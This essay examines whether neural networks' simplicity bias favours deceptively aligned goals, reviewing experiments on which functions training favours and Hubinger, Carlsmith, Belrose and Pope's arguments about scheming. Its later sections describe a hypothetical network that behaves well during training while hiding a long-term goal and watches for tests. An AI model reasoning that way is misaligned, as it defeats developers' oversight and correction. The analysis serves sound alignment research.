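Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether some functions take up more of the space of possible weight settings than others. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, one binary output and about 2,000 weights. They drew up to 10 billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared again and again, although 10 billion draws would almost certainly produce no repeats if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. A curve fitted to the observed frequencies implied that the most likely function was about 10^39 times as likely as the least likely.

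All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Because nobody can calculate K(f), the team used a practical version of the bound,

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aC(f) + b)

where C(f) is the Lempel–Ziv complexity and a and b are constants for the network. This version is a well-tested assumption rather than a theorem. The results were similar for other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and how often its output changes when one input changes. These measures agreed only roughly with one another, so the experiment can't single out one of them as the kind of simplicity that networks favour.

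The team also drew random weights for a four-layer image network and looked at its labels for 1,000 photographs. For this network they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a very similar input with a different label. Labellings with a low ratio were again more probable.

### How closely gradient descent matches random sampling

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a path through weight space and could in principle prefer quite different functions from those favoured by drawing weights at random. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods directly. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and calculates each step from a small random batch of examples.

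In the main experiment, networks learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using 10,000 training images. The team trained a million networks from different starting weights, stopped each one once it made no errors on the training images, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. Two networks counted as having the same function if they gave the same 100 labels. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of labels.

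Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the team couldn't sample that side directly. They estimated it with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two methods found largely the same functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under each method, and the probabilities the two methods gave to each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The agreement broke down when 20 percent of the training labels were replaced with random ones.

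| | Correct training labels | 20 percent random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gradient descent's results that random sampling also found | 97.70 percent | 24.3 percent |
| Share of random sampling's results that gradient descent also found | 99.96 percent | 99.3 percent |
| Average test error, gradient descent | 1.88 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Average test error, random sampling | 1.61 percent | 5.80 percent |

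With random labels, gradient descent still found nearly all the functions with large volumes, but most of its results were functions that random sampling hardly ever produced. Mingard and colleagues suggest that when volumes differ enormously, training is likely to find the functions with the largest volumes whatever path it takes. Random labels rule out the simplest functions and leave a huge number of others with more similar volumes, so the details of the path have more effect on which function training finds.

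The match was also strong for photographs of clothing, and reasonable but looser for film reviews and a small set of radar measurements. Several variants of gradient descent gave similar results, but training details still had an effect. With one variant, increasing the number of examples in each batch from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent.

These results are good evidence about image labels but much weaker evidence about goals. Even with the close match, gradient descent could shift the odds between two goals by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. The experiment also can't distinguish networks that agree on all 100 test images, so a similar test could count a network like Anna, who cares about the plants, and one like Carl, who wants the orchids, as the same function.

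### Weakening the bias on purpose

Networks favour simple functions, but some other property could explain why they do well on new examples. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test this by changing the strength of the bias towards simple functions and seeing whether performance changes with it.

The effect of a network's starting weights on its bias towards simplicity depends on its activation function, the rule by which a unit turns its total input into an output. In deep networks that use tanh, an S-shaped curve, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias. Doing so has almost no effect in networks that use ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

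The task again used functions of seven binary digits. For each target function, the team trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random would do no better than guessing. Networks predicted simple targets well with a narrow distribution (a standard deviation of 1) but much worse with a wide one (a standard deviation of 8). Neither did well on very complex targets.

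Even with the weakened bias, the simplest functions in the networks with widely spread weights were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. There are roughly 2^K functions with complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally probable, which is close to what the team found for the narrow distribution. But if the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

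Mingard and colleagues then predicted the results of training without simulating it. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by the chance that the functions closest to the target at that level fit the training data. For example, a function that disagrees with the target on 10 percent of inputs has a 0.9^64 chance of fitting 64 random examples, or about one in 850. The predictions captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for three targets and several sizes of training set.

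The team also discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. For a learner without bias, raising this limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the error. For the strongly biased networks, raising the limit made little difference because they rarely learned the more complex functions anyway.

Networks with a strong simplicity bias most often settled on a function simpler than the target, while those with the weaker bias tended to settle on a more complex one. If goals behave like these functions, a strong simplicity bias could lead training to a goal that fits all the examples but is simpler than the intended one. Ben, the gardener who aims for wet soil, would be a case of this if wet soil is the simpler goal.

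Deeper tanh networks and wider starting distributions also gave more complex random functions and worse predictions on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. These networks were too large for the team to repeat the full calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism is less direct.

### Architecture and activation function

The tanh results show that simplicity bias varies between neural networks. Two architectures can fit the same data equally well but favour different functions. Parity shows how large the difference can be. One ordinary unit can't compute the parity of two digits, but a unit that computes a cosine can do it with one weight shared by both digits.

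Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that activation functions and the weights of normalization layers (which rescale the signals inside a network) can change the strength of the bias towards simplicity. In 2025 they had networks learn new activation functions and found that different tasks benefit from biases of different strengths. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney's group concluded that the activation function ReLU is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data.

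Most of these experiments used tiny networks. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of much larger networks from OpenAI that match images with text. They split pictures into low frequencies, which carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They then blended one picture's low or high frequencies into another picture step by step and measured how much the network's output changed. Much greater sensitivity to low frequencies than to high ones indicates a strong bias towards smooth functions.

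A CLIP network with the ResNet-50 architecture, fine-tuned on small colour photographs with no adjustment to its bias, had a ratio of 1.59. Replacing its ReLU units with smoother ones raised the ratio to as much as 2.42. A transformer-based CLIP network had a ratio of 3.18 without any such change. An older measure, the total change in output between two pictures, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 for the ResNet-50 networks, so it did not show the effect. Whether researchers find a change in simplicity bias can therefore depend on the measure they use.

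Among these networks, a stronger bias went with higher accuracy on pictures unlike the training data, but also with less resistance to adversarial attacks. In these attacks, someone calculates tiny changes to a picture that make that particular network misclassify it.

CLIP networks are still small compared with current language models, and classifying pictures is a much narrower task than acting as an assistant. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference for simplicity. Results from small networks are therefore weak evidence about which goals a large language model will learn.

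### The objection about Occam's razor

Even where training favours simple functions, this doesn't explain why they should be right about new cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent accounts of deep learning, including the one in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, don't explain it either.

Classical statistical learning theory connects good predictions to the simplicity of a whole class of models. A class is simple in this sense if there is a limit to how many points it can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines can separate the three corners of a triangle into any two groups, but no set of four points allows this. The theory's central theorem is that a class has a general guarantee of a small gap between training error and true error if and only if it has such a limit. The individual models don't need to be simple, so a class containing just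 two enormous lookup tables gets an excellent guarantee.

This theory doesn't explain why large networks work, because they can fit even random labels. They also predict well after fitting noisy data perfectly. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, a network that makes no training errors must still have an error rate of at least 10 percent on new data from the same source. No theorem can therefore guarantee a gap between training error and error on new data smaller than 10 percentage points, however much data there is.

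In newer explanations, training picks a simple function from all those that fit the data, where "simple" may mean that it is smooth, has small weights or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these are properties of single models and depend on a choice of language. They know of no theorem that connects these properties to good predictions, as classical theory does for the simplicity of classes of models. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

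Compression bounds turn a network's short description into a guarantee about its error on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the guarantee is strong only if the networks that fit the data compress well, and that expecting this requires an assumption about the data. They are right about what we can expect in advance, but once developers have a network that does compress well, the guarantee holds without any assumption that the world is simple.

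But the guarantee holds for any code chosen before seeing the data, even one that gives short codewords to complicated functions. This supports the objection, because the proof doesn't rely on the functions being simple in any ordinary sense.

Another partial answer is a theorem in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024). The paper defines a small programming language and shows that a network can carry out any program in it and still have a short description. If a short program generated the labels, then among the networks that fit enough examples, the one with the shortest description will almost certainly predict new examples well. For instance, about 14,000 random examples, ignoring constant factors, are enough to learn which numbers up to a million are prime with an error of around 0.1 percent. Always answering "not prime" would give an error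 of about 8 percent.

The theorem concerns an ideal learner that always finds the shortest network, which gradient descent may not do. It also assumes noise-free data generated by a short program. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that a preference for simplicity works when the data are simple, but the objection is about what justifies assuming that they are.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify a simplicity bias. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too strong to believe in general. The second is to argue that people make data simple by how they choose, sort and label it. The third is to look for separate reasons in each field. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that natural images have particular statistical patterns that deep networks are good at finding. The third approach seems the most promising, and it fits the finding that the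 best strength of simplicity bias differs between tasks. However, under this approach, success in classifying images gives little reason to expect success elsewhere.

That drawback is serious for goals. Developers can use new photographs to check whether a network's bias suits photographs, but checking whether it suits the intended goal requires situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Without such situations, they need a specific reason to think that the simplest goal is the intended one. It might not be in the gardening example, because a network could read soil moisture from a single sensor but would have to judge plant health from leaves, roots, season and weather together. A bias towards smooth functions might then favour Ben's goal over Anna's, even if both goals had equally short names in the network's world model.

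## The argument that simplicity favours deceptive goals

Rainy weeks in training would expose Ben, who aims for wet soil, but not Carl, who behaves as intended until he can take the orchids. If networks like Anna and Carl behave identically throughout training, the result depends on which kind training tends to find. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that training will probably find one like Carl, partly because of simplicity bias.

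Hubinger illustrates such tendencies with a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Colour and shape work equally well in training. When someone swaps the colours, the network consistently classifies by colour, so something other than the data determined which feature it uses.

### Three networks with the same behaviour

Hubinger assumes that training is so hard and varied that a network can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. One agent he mentions learned to run to the right-hand edge of the screen instead of to a gold coin, because the coin was always at that edge. Developers can correct this by moving the coin, and Hubinger imagines that they have removed every such shortcut. That rules out Ben and leaves three kinds of network.

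An internally aligned network is like Anna. It has the intended goal written out in its own weights. A corrigibly aligned network aims to find out what the developers want and do that. It is like a fourth gardener, Dora, who has no feelings about plants but wants to do whatever the household wants. A deceptively aligned network is like Carl. Hubinger compares the three kinds of network to people who all follow the Bible faithfully for different reasons, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris.

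| Class | Gardener | Follower of the Bible | What the goal has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Anna | Jesus Christ, who has the same values as God | The whole intended goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | Dora | Martin Luther, who studies the text to learn what it requires | A reliable pointer to what the developers want |
| Deceptively aligned | Carl | Blaise Pascal, who would rather do mathematics but fears hell | Any long-term goal |

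Dora's pointer has to be accurate. A duckling that cares about the first thing it sees will usually care about its mother, but if a person raises it, it will care about the person. Similarly, a network might learn to follow one particular manager's instructions, or the instructions in a file on one computer, and either goal differs from the intended one in some situations.

Hubinger calls the whole scheme a simplified story and expects real networks to be a messy mixture of the three.

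### The argument in four premises

Hubinger treats a network as a world model, a planner that finds ways to achieve goals, and a goal. His argument from simplicity then has four premises:

1. Every candidate network needs the same world model and the same planner, so the candidates differ in length only because of their goals.
2. The more complex the intended goal is, the more bits an aligned network needs to specify it or point to it.
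3. A deceptive network can have any long-term goal, including the shortest one, however complex the intended goal is.
4. Training selects the shortest network that fits the data.

It follows that if the intended goal is complex enough, training selects a deceptive network.

As an invented example, suppose the world model and planner take 10 million bits in every network. Writing out the intended goal takes another 10,000 bits, the shortest reliable pointer to it takes 50, and the shortest long-term goal takes 10. The deceptive network is then 9,990 bits shorter than the internally aligned one but only 40 bits shorter than the corrigibly aligned one.

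Hubinger considers the size of this gap very important. He describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that they must supply that much extra selection to get an aligned network. If the gap is 10 bits, he thinks a fairly simple measure might be enough, such as training several networks and combining them. If it is 10,000 bits, developers may have to redesign training completely. His best guess is that the gap favours deception, but he doesn't estimate its size.

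The conclusion also depends on the intended goal being complex. Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* that developers might train a network for something as simple as collecting gold coins within one episode. Hubinger himself has suggested with colleagues that predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which makes him less worried about pretraining. Carlsmith doesn't see why prediction error should be much simpler than reward, which a network could also pursue for its own sake. Hubinger thinks it unlikely that a network would care about the reward signal itself, because the signal is usually hard to describe in terms of the things the network deals with.

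### Whether deception needs extra machinery

The first premise is that Carl needs nothing in his description that Anna doesn't also need. But Carl has to work out that behaving well serves his goal and recognise when he can safely stop. Carlsmith suggests that a network might need extra weights for this reasoning, in which case the deceptive network would have a shorter goal but a longer planner.

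Hubinger's answer relies on the difference between weights and activations, the temporary values that a network calculates while it processes an input. A planner that can find means to any end can also work out when deception would serve its goal, so the weights don't need to store that plan. Carl doesn't need a stored rule to water the plants on Tuesday, because he can derive it each time from his wish for the orchids and his knowledge of the household. On this account, deception takes more computation but not a longer description.

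The answer is convincing only if the planner is general. If a network consists largely of habits for particular situations, as Belrose and Pope think, deception may need its own habits. Carl's advantage over Dora in the example is also only forty bits, the length of five characters of text, so a very short addition to his planner would cancel it.

A network could save computation by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Carlsmith points out that the stored conclusion might take up weights, much as a goal does. Gradient descent might keep the conclusion, which produces the good behaviour, and discard the goal that led to it.

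### What remains once the network has pointers

In the example, the internally aligned network has a goal of 10,000 bits. But a network that already understands the intended goal can instead use a pointer to it of perhaps 50 bits, so most of the deceptive network's apparent advantage in simplicity disappears.

The argument can also be made for goals that are pointers into the network's world model. Carlsmith imagines that the world model stores the intended goal at location 12,634 and reward at location 35,364. If at least one goal that would motivate deception is among the first 100 locations, it is easier to point to than the other two. He thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument, at least among those that consider only the finished networks. In binary, 12,634 takes 14 digits and 100 takes 7, so pointing to the deceptive goal takes 7 fewer bits than pointing to the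 intended one. Under a standard simplicity prior, that gives odds of 128 to 1 in favour of the deceptive goal.

This version of the argument no longer requires human values to be complex. It requires only that some concepts be easier than others for a network to turn into goals, and that a great many of them could serve as the goal. But it gives us no way to estimate the size of the simplicity advantage. We have some sense of whether honesty is a more complex concept than hydrogen, but almost none of which would be easier to connect to a network's planner.

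### Which deceptive goal training would produce

If training selects only for the shortest network, it should select one particular deceptive goal. Carlsmith supposes that the shortest long-term goal is maximizing hydrogen. A network trained entirely on collecting gold coins should then end up with that goal, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. He is sceptical of this prediction. People who worry about deception usually describe goals that developed from training, such as acquiring gold objects for all time.

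A defender could answer that frequent use gives a concept a shorter name, so a gardening network would have a shorter name for orchids than for hydrogen. But the same effect shortens the name of the intended goal. The developers reward plant health, and hardly anything is more relevant in training than what they reward, so plant health should have one of the shortest names. The more closely we tie simplicity to relevance in training, the smaller Carl's advantage over Anna becomes.

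### Fifty bits as a share and as odds

Even if we accept a saving of 50 bits, its importance is unclear. If each bit takes one weight to store, the saving is a negligible share of a network with a trillion weights. But under a strict simplicity prior, it favours the simpler goal by odds of 2^50 to 1.

Both calculations are correct, but they describe different ways training might favour short descriptions. To compare them, suppose training gives a network with a k-bit description a weight of 2^(−βk), where β measures how strongly training penalises each bit.

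| Penalty per bit (β) | Odds from a 50-bit saving |
|---|---|
| 1, the strict prior | 2^50, about a million billion to 1 |
| 0.8 | 2^40, about a trillion to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2^10, about a thousand to 1 |
| 0.02 | 2 to 1 |
| 0 | Even |

The share matters if the reason training favours simple networks is that unused weights can do other useful work. Carlsmith finds this explanation the most convincing. A network that saves 50 weights on its goal can use them to perform better, and training then favours it because it gets more reward. But 50 weights out of a trillion would improve performance so little that other factors, such as when the developers happen to stop training, could easily outweigh the effect. If this explanation is right, β is close to zero for goals.

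The odds matter if training behaves like drawing weights at random until a network fits the data. Suppose a pointer works only when 50 particular weights have the right signs. Then only one in 2^50 random settings works, even if the network has a trillion other weights. If the network has many places that could hold a pointer, Anna's pointer and Carl's both become more likely by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change.

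Gradient descent matched random sampling well in the experiments on image labels, but such a test couldn't distinguish Anna from Carl. Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained network instead of random weights, so the weights that matter are those near the pretrained ones. Nobody has measured β for goals. The strict reading therefore has no direct support, and the reassuring reading holds only if spare capacity is the main reason training favours simple networks.

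Developers can't easily overcome a 50-bit gap by trial and error. If the odds against an aligned network were 1,024 to 1 (a 10-bit gap), they could expect to get one in about a thousand training runs, although they would still have to recognise it. At 2^50 to 1, they would need about a million billion runs.

### Counting goals

Hubinger also gives a version of the argument that counts networks instead of comparing lengths. There is essentially one Christ, because only one set of values is exactly right. There are several Luthers, because several pointers can identify those values. There are an enormous number of Pascals, because almost any long-term goal gives a network a reason to behave well in training. If training picks from all the networks that fit, it will probably produce a Pascal.

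Hubinger treats the two arguments as nearly the same, and says that the simplest member of each class usually approximates the whole class well. But the arguments can reach different conclusions. Suppose that every goal has a pointer of exactly 50 bits and that one goal in 1,024 would motivate deception. No deceptive goal then has a shorter pointer than the intended one, so the simplicity argument gives no reason to expect deception. The counting argument still favours deception by 2^40 to 1, because there are 2^40 deceptive goals and one intended goal. The simplicity argument also implies that deceptive networks will tend to share a few very simple goals, whereas the counting argument implies that their goals will be varied and mostly unremarkable.

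Carlsmith separates counting arguments from simplicity arguments for a related reason. Someone can make a counting argument without knowing whether training favours simplicity, or what else it favours, whereas a simplicity argument assumes that training favours simplicity.

### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use the same form of argument to reach a plainly false conclusion, that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits. The argument is that there are far more ways to overfit than to generalize, because only a network that generalizes has to give the right answers outside its training data.

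One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the training problems has about 430 million digits. If we picked one of those functions at random, the chance that it got even half of the other problems right would be about one in 10 to the power 185 million. Yet the network learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. Counting functions this way also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions, but in practice they usually generalize better.

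Networks can also represent functions that generalise badly, so an inability to do so doesn't explain why trained networks generalise well. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on extra examples. The networks still classified nearly all the training data correctly but did little better than chance on new data. Many of them had weights close to those of a normally trained network, so gradient descent passes near many bad solutions without settling on one.

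Hubinger replied that the parody gives equal weight to each function, whereas a sound argument would count the programs or weight settings that produce each function. If Solomonoff's typing monkey fills a long tape with random bits, the probability that the tape starts with a given k-bit program is 2^(−k).

Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A program that looks up every answer in a table has to get the 992 training answers right, at about 14.3 bits each, which fixes about 14,200 bits. The rest of the table can contain anything. Together, the programs that overfit in this way make up about 2^(−14,200) of all programs, compared with 2^(−1,000) for addition. Counting programs therefore correctly favours the network that generalizes, by more than 13,000 bits.

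The same count can be applied to deception. Suppose a program has a place for a long-term goal, and the next 50 bits on the tape determine the goal. For the intended goal, all 50 bits have to be right. If every goal would motivate deception, none of those bits matters, and deceptive programs are 2^50 times as common as programs with the intended goal. If only one goal in 1,024 would motivate deception, and deception needs 15 bits of extra code, the advantage falls to 2^25, or about 34 million to one. The parody therefore doesn't refute the counting argument, but the argument's result depends on numbers that nobody knows.

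Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, this time of the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could give the same answer to every new problem, which is simpler than adding, so a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting. This parody is weaker than the first because such a network would still have to store the 992 training answers, and the rule for addition is shorter than that list. Carlsmith similarly objects in the discussion of the essay that fitting the data and then switching to a quite different function doesn't seem simple.

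### Whether ignorance justifies equal odds

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but it also has countless orientations, and if we treated those as equally likely we would expect it to come to rest on a corner.

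They also cite Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is one third if we choose the two end points at random, one half if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure. Similarly, counting goals, programs or weight settings can give different odds of deception, and only weight settings are close to what training works with.

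Replying in the same discussion, Carlsmith defends a looser argument that the possibility of deception deserves real weight because there seem to be many ways to end up deceptive. If we know that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to give a high probability to Chinese food. Suppose we also guessed that he went to the cinema last week, because the city has many more cinemas than golf courses, and then learned that he went golfing. That wrong guess doesn't obviously show that counting restaurants is unreasonable. Evidence about his taste in food would change our estimate.

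This is correct but limited, and it shows that the looser argument establishes little. The looser argument is a reason to take deception seriously when we know nothing else, and any good evidence about training should quickly replace it. Carlsmith himself describes it as a move towards agnosticism.

Belrose and Pope believe that such evidence already points against deception, and put the probability that it arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. One of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a deceptive network has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. But whether deception counts as abrupt depends on how it is described. Carl's actions change suddenly when he gets the greenhouse key, but he pursues the same goal before and after.

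Another of their reasons is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. This reason is weaker for current models, which can write out many steps before they answer.

Deep learning's success at avoiding overfitting is also weaker evidence than it looks. Unlike an overfitted network, a deceptive one does well on new examples of the same kind as its training data. The addition network shows that training has some useful preference among functions that fit the data, but Anna and Carl could both satisfy that preference.

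### Why the universal prior may be malign

The tape of random bits is the basis of the universal prior, Solomonoff's idealised simplicity prior over all programs. A predictor using this prior considers every program that has reproduced a sequence so far and weights each program's prediction of the next item by 2^(−k), where k is the program's length in bits. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such a predictor could be malign, meaning that programs with goals of their own could control its predictions.

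The universal prior ignores running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe, including one in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that somebody in another universe is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe's output match the data that person has seen, and change it when a false prediction would benefit the beings.

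This works only if their program is shorter than an honest one. An honest program must describe our laws of physics and then locate one stream of data, such as an instrument's readings. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the laws take 400 bits and the location takes 600. The program that simulates the other universe might also need 400 bits for its laws, plus 100 to find the beings' output. The beings can choose to imitate only streams on which important decisions depend. If there are 2^200 such streams and the beings divide their effort equally, singling out one stream adds 200 bits. The total is 700 bits instead of 1,000, so their prediction has 2^300 times the weight of the honest one. Nobody knows whether the real figures would also favour the beings.

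The universal prior does guarantee a limit on the number of mistakes. If the prediction follows the weighted majority, every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The honest program starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000) and never loses any of it, so there can be at most about 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence. But the guarantee doesn't restrict when the mistakes occur, and the beings, like Carl, may need only one.

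Belrose and Pope suggest that this speculation inspired much of the writing on deceptive networks, and object that neural networks look nothing like the universal prior, which no physical computer could run. They are right that a trained network can't contain the simulated history of a universe. Hubinger's argument doesn't require one, because its deceptive planner is the network itself. Christiano's argument is relevant mainly as a reason to doubt that a purer preference for short programs would be safer.

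### The extra computation that deception requires

Christiano's beings and Carl's reasoning both take time to run. A speed prior gives a program less weight the more computation it uses, and Hubinger accepts that deceptive networks do worse under such a prior. Carl uses more computation than Anna because he first has to conclude that he should do what she would do, whereas she can start work on her goal at once.

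Carlsmith tries to compare this extra reasoning with the saving from a simpler goal. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten steps, deception uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation. On his cautious estimate, representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of the weights, or 0.0001 percent. The first percentage is a thousand times the second, and with a 50-weight pointer it would be 20 million times as large. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more, although he calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could be too small to matter.

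This comparison assumes that 1 percent of the computation matters about as much as 1 percent of the weights. In a common way of combining length and time, doubling the running time is equivalent to adding one bit of length. A 0.1 percent increase in running time then adds log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits, which is trivial next to a saving of 50 bits. The comparison therefore favours Anna when measured in shares but Carl when measured in bits. Choosing between these measures again requires knowing how training weighs a bit, and also how it weighs computation against length, and both are unknown.

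The extra reasoning could take more than ten steps, because Carl also has to check repeatedly whether the household is really away or only testing him. Carlsmith compares this to planning a crime in a heavily policed state where officers constantly set traps. If Carl checks too often, his gardening suffers and training corrects him, but if he rarely checks, he misses his chance. Active sabotage would take still more reasoning, just as a spy in a weapons laboratory finds it harder to damage the project than to appear loyal. However, a network with a memory could decide once to behave well and not reconsider for each input.

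Carlsmith mentions another possible advantage for Anna, though he puts little weight on it. If two equally clever people stacked bricks for a million years, one out of love for brick-stacking and the other for a payment at the end, we might expect the enthusiast to do better because of the small tastes and habits that come with caring about the work.

### Double descent

Developers could try to use the speed prior by training networks that have barely enough computation for the task. Hubinger doubts that such networks would be good enough to compete, and cites double descent as evidence. In double descent, a network's error on new data first falls as the network gets larger, then rises to a peak at about the size where the network can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again.

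Hubinger shows that, among language models trained to translate with internal representations of different sizes, the smallest models that fitted the training data almost perfectly did worst on new text. He thinks larger models do better because they have room for algorithms that take more computation but have shorter descriptions, and real data come from sources with short descriptions. He therefore expects developers to move towards stronger simplicity bias and weaker speed bias as they look for models that generalize better.

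The evidence is indirect, because the experiment varied the number of weights, which is related to running time but isn't the same thing. At the peak, there are also very few ways for a model to fit its data, including any errors in them, and that alone could explain the poor results. A large model with a mild penalty for lengthy reasoning would have more ways to fit its data. Hubinger suggests a test of his account, which predicts that double descent would disappear if models became available in order of simplicity instead of size.

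Hubinger also considers a penalty on the average computation per input instead of the maximum. A model that writes out its reasoning could face this pressure if it benefits from reaching each answer in as few steps as possible. On easy inputs, deceptive reasoning would be wasted computation. On hard inputs that need long reasoning anyway, he thinks deception might still be the easiest way to find the right answer, so such a network could be deceptive on some inputs and not others.

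### When the path matters more than the end point

All these arguments compare finished networks. They rely on what Hubinger calls low path dependence, in which similar training runs reach essentially the same solution. With high path dependence, the solution depends on what the network learns first and on which changes improve it at each step.

Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. Networks that learn arithmetic sometimes make little progress on new problems for a long time and then arrive at the exact algorithm. This suggests that training tends to reach the same result, as does the close match between gradient descent and random sampling. But when researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, on identical data, some copies generalized very differently from others. Reinforcement learning can also succeed on one run and fail on the next with the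 same settings. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

If the path training takes does affect which network results, the argument from simplicity is much weaker, because training may never reach the shortest network. Hubinger replies that deception is still likely, for reasons unrelated to description length. He assumes that a network begins with rough proxies for the intended goal, such as green leaves for a gardener, and asks which changes would improve the network fastest.

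- **To become internally aligned,** the network has to perfect its proxies before it understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because each further correction to a good proxy brings less improvement, and learning about the world brings more.
- **To become corrigibly aligned,** it has to replace the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want. Its understanding of the world makes this possible, but every inaccuracy in the pointer costs performance, so training has to make many small corrections.
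- **To become deceptively aligned,** it only has to extend its proxies into the future, from green leaves this week to green leaves for ever. If the planner sees that it must survive training to get them, it immediately uses everything it knows about what the developers want.

After the third change, the network's goal no longer affects its behaviour in training, so the rewards stop correcting the goal and the network keeps whatever proxy it had at that moment. This version avoids the prediction about hydrogen because the deceptive goal is left over from early training. The two halves of Hubinger's case therefore don't reinforce each other. Both imply deception, but they give different reasons for it and predict different goals.

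A weak point of the third path is that gradient descent makes small changes, and a slightly longer horizon may bring no benefit. If Carl cares about the orchids one day ahead and the key is three months away, caring two days ahead gives him no reason to behave well, and it may distract him from today's work. Training would have to extend his horizon a long way before deception brought any benefit, unless the developers were already rewarding success over long periods.

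Pretraining also complicates the question of whether knowledge or goals come first. Developers now spend far more computation on it than on fine-tuning, and Hubinger takes this as a sign that networks learn about the world before they acquire accurate goals. A network could then become deceptive while its goals are still inaccurate. But a language model also understands instructions and ordinary ethics before fine-tuning gives it any lasting goals. It may therefore already contain a pointer to what the developers want when fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning could produce Dora before the network has the kind of long-term goal that Carl protects.

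Developers could check during training which of these comes first. Hubinger recommends examining a network's proxies early, before it has any reason to hide them, because he expects that correcting an already deceptive network would mostly teach it to be more careful.

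## Experiments on which generalization training selects

Experiments can't yet show how often training would produce Carl instead of Anna. But researchers can train a network on data that fit more than one rule, then see which rule it follows on new data. In some of these experiments, researchers measure how simple each rule is. In others, they only assume that one rule is simpler, so the results are weaker evidence about simplicity bias.

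### How much data it takes to change a learner's rule

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats training as a search for the shortest two-part code for the labels in a dataset. Suppose a rule takes L bits to describe. Even someone who knew the true probabilities would need H bits on average to encode each label, and someone who relies on the rule's probabilities needs D bits more. With N examples, the expected total is

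L + N × (H + D)

The excess D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's. H is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect which total is shorter.

Now compare a simple rule with a complex one that predicts better. With little data the simple rule gives the shorter total, but it wastes some bits on every example. The two totals are equal when

L_simple + N × D_simple = L_complex + N × D_complex

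Solving for N gives the dataset size at which an ideal learner switches rules:

N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

Suppose the complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the simple one and saves 0.05 bits per example. The learner switches to the complex rule at 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the complex rule saves only 5,000 bits, so the learner stays with the simple one. With 400,000, it saves 20,000 bits, twice the extra bits needed to describe it.

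### Coloured digits

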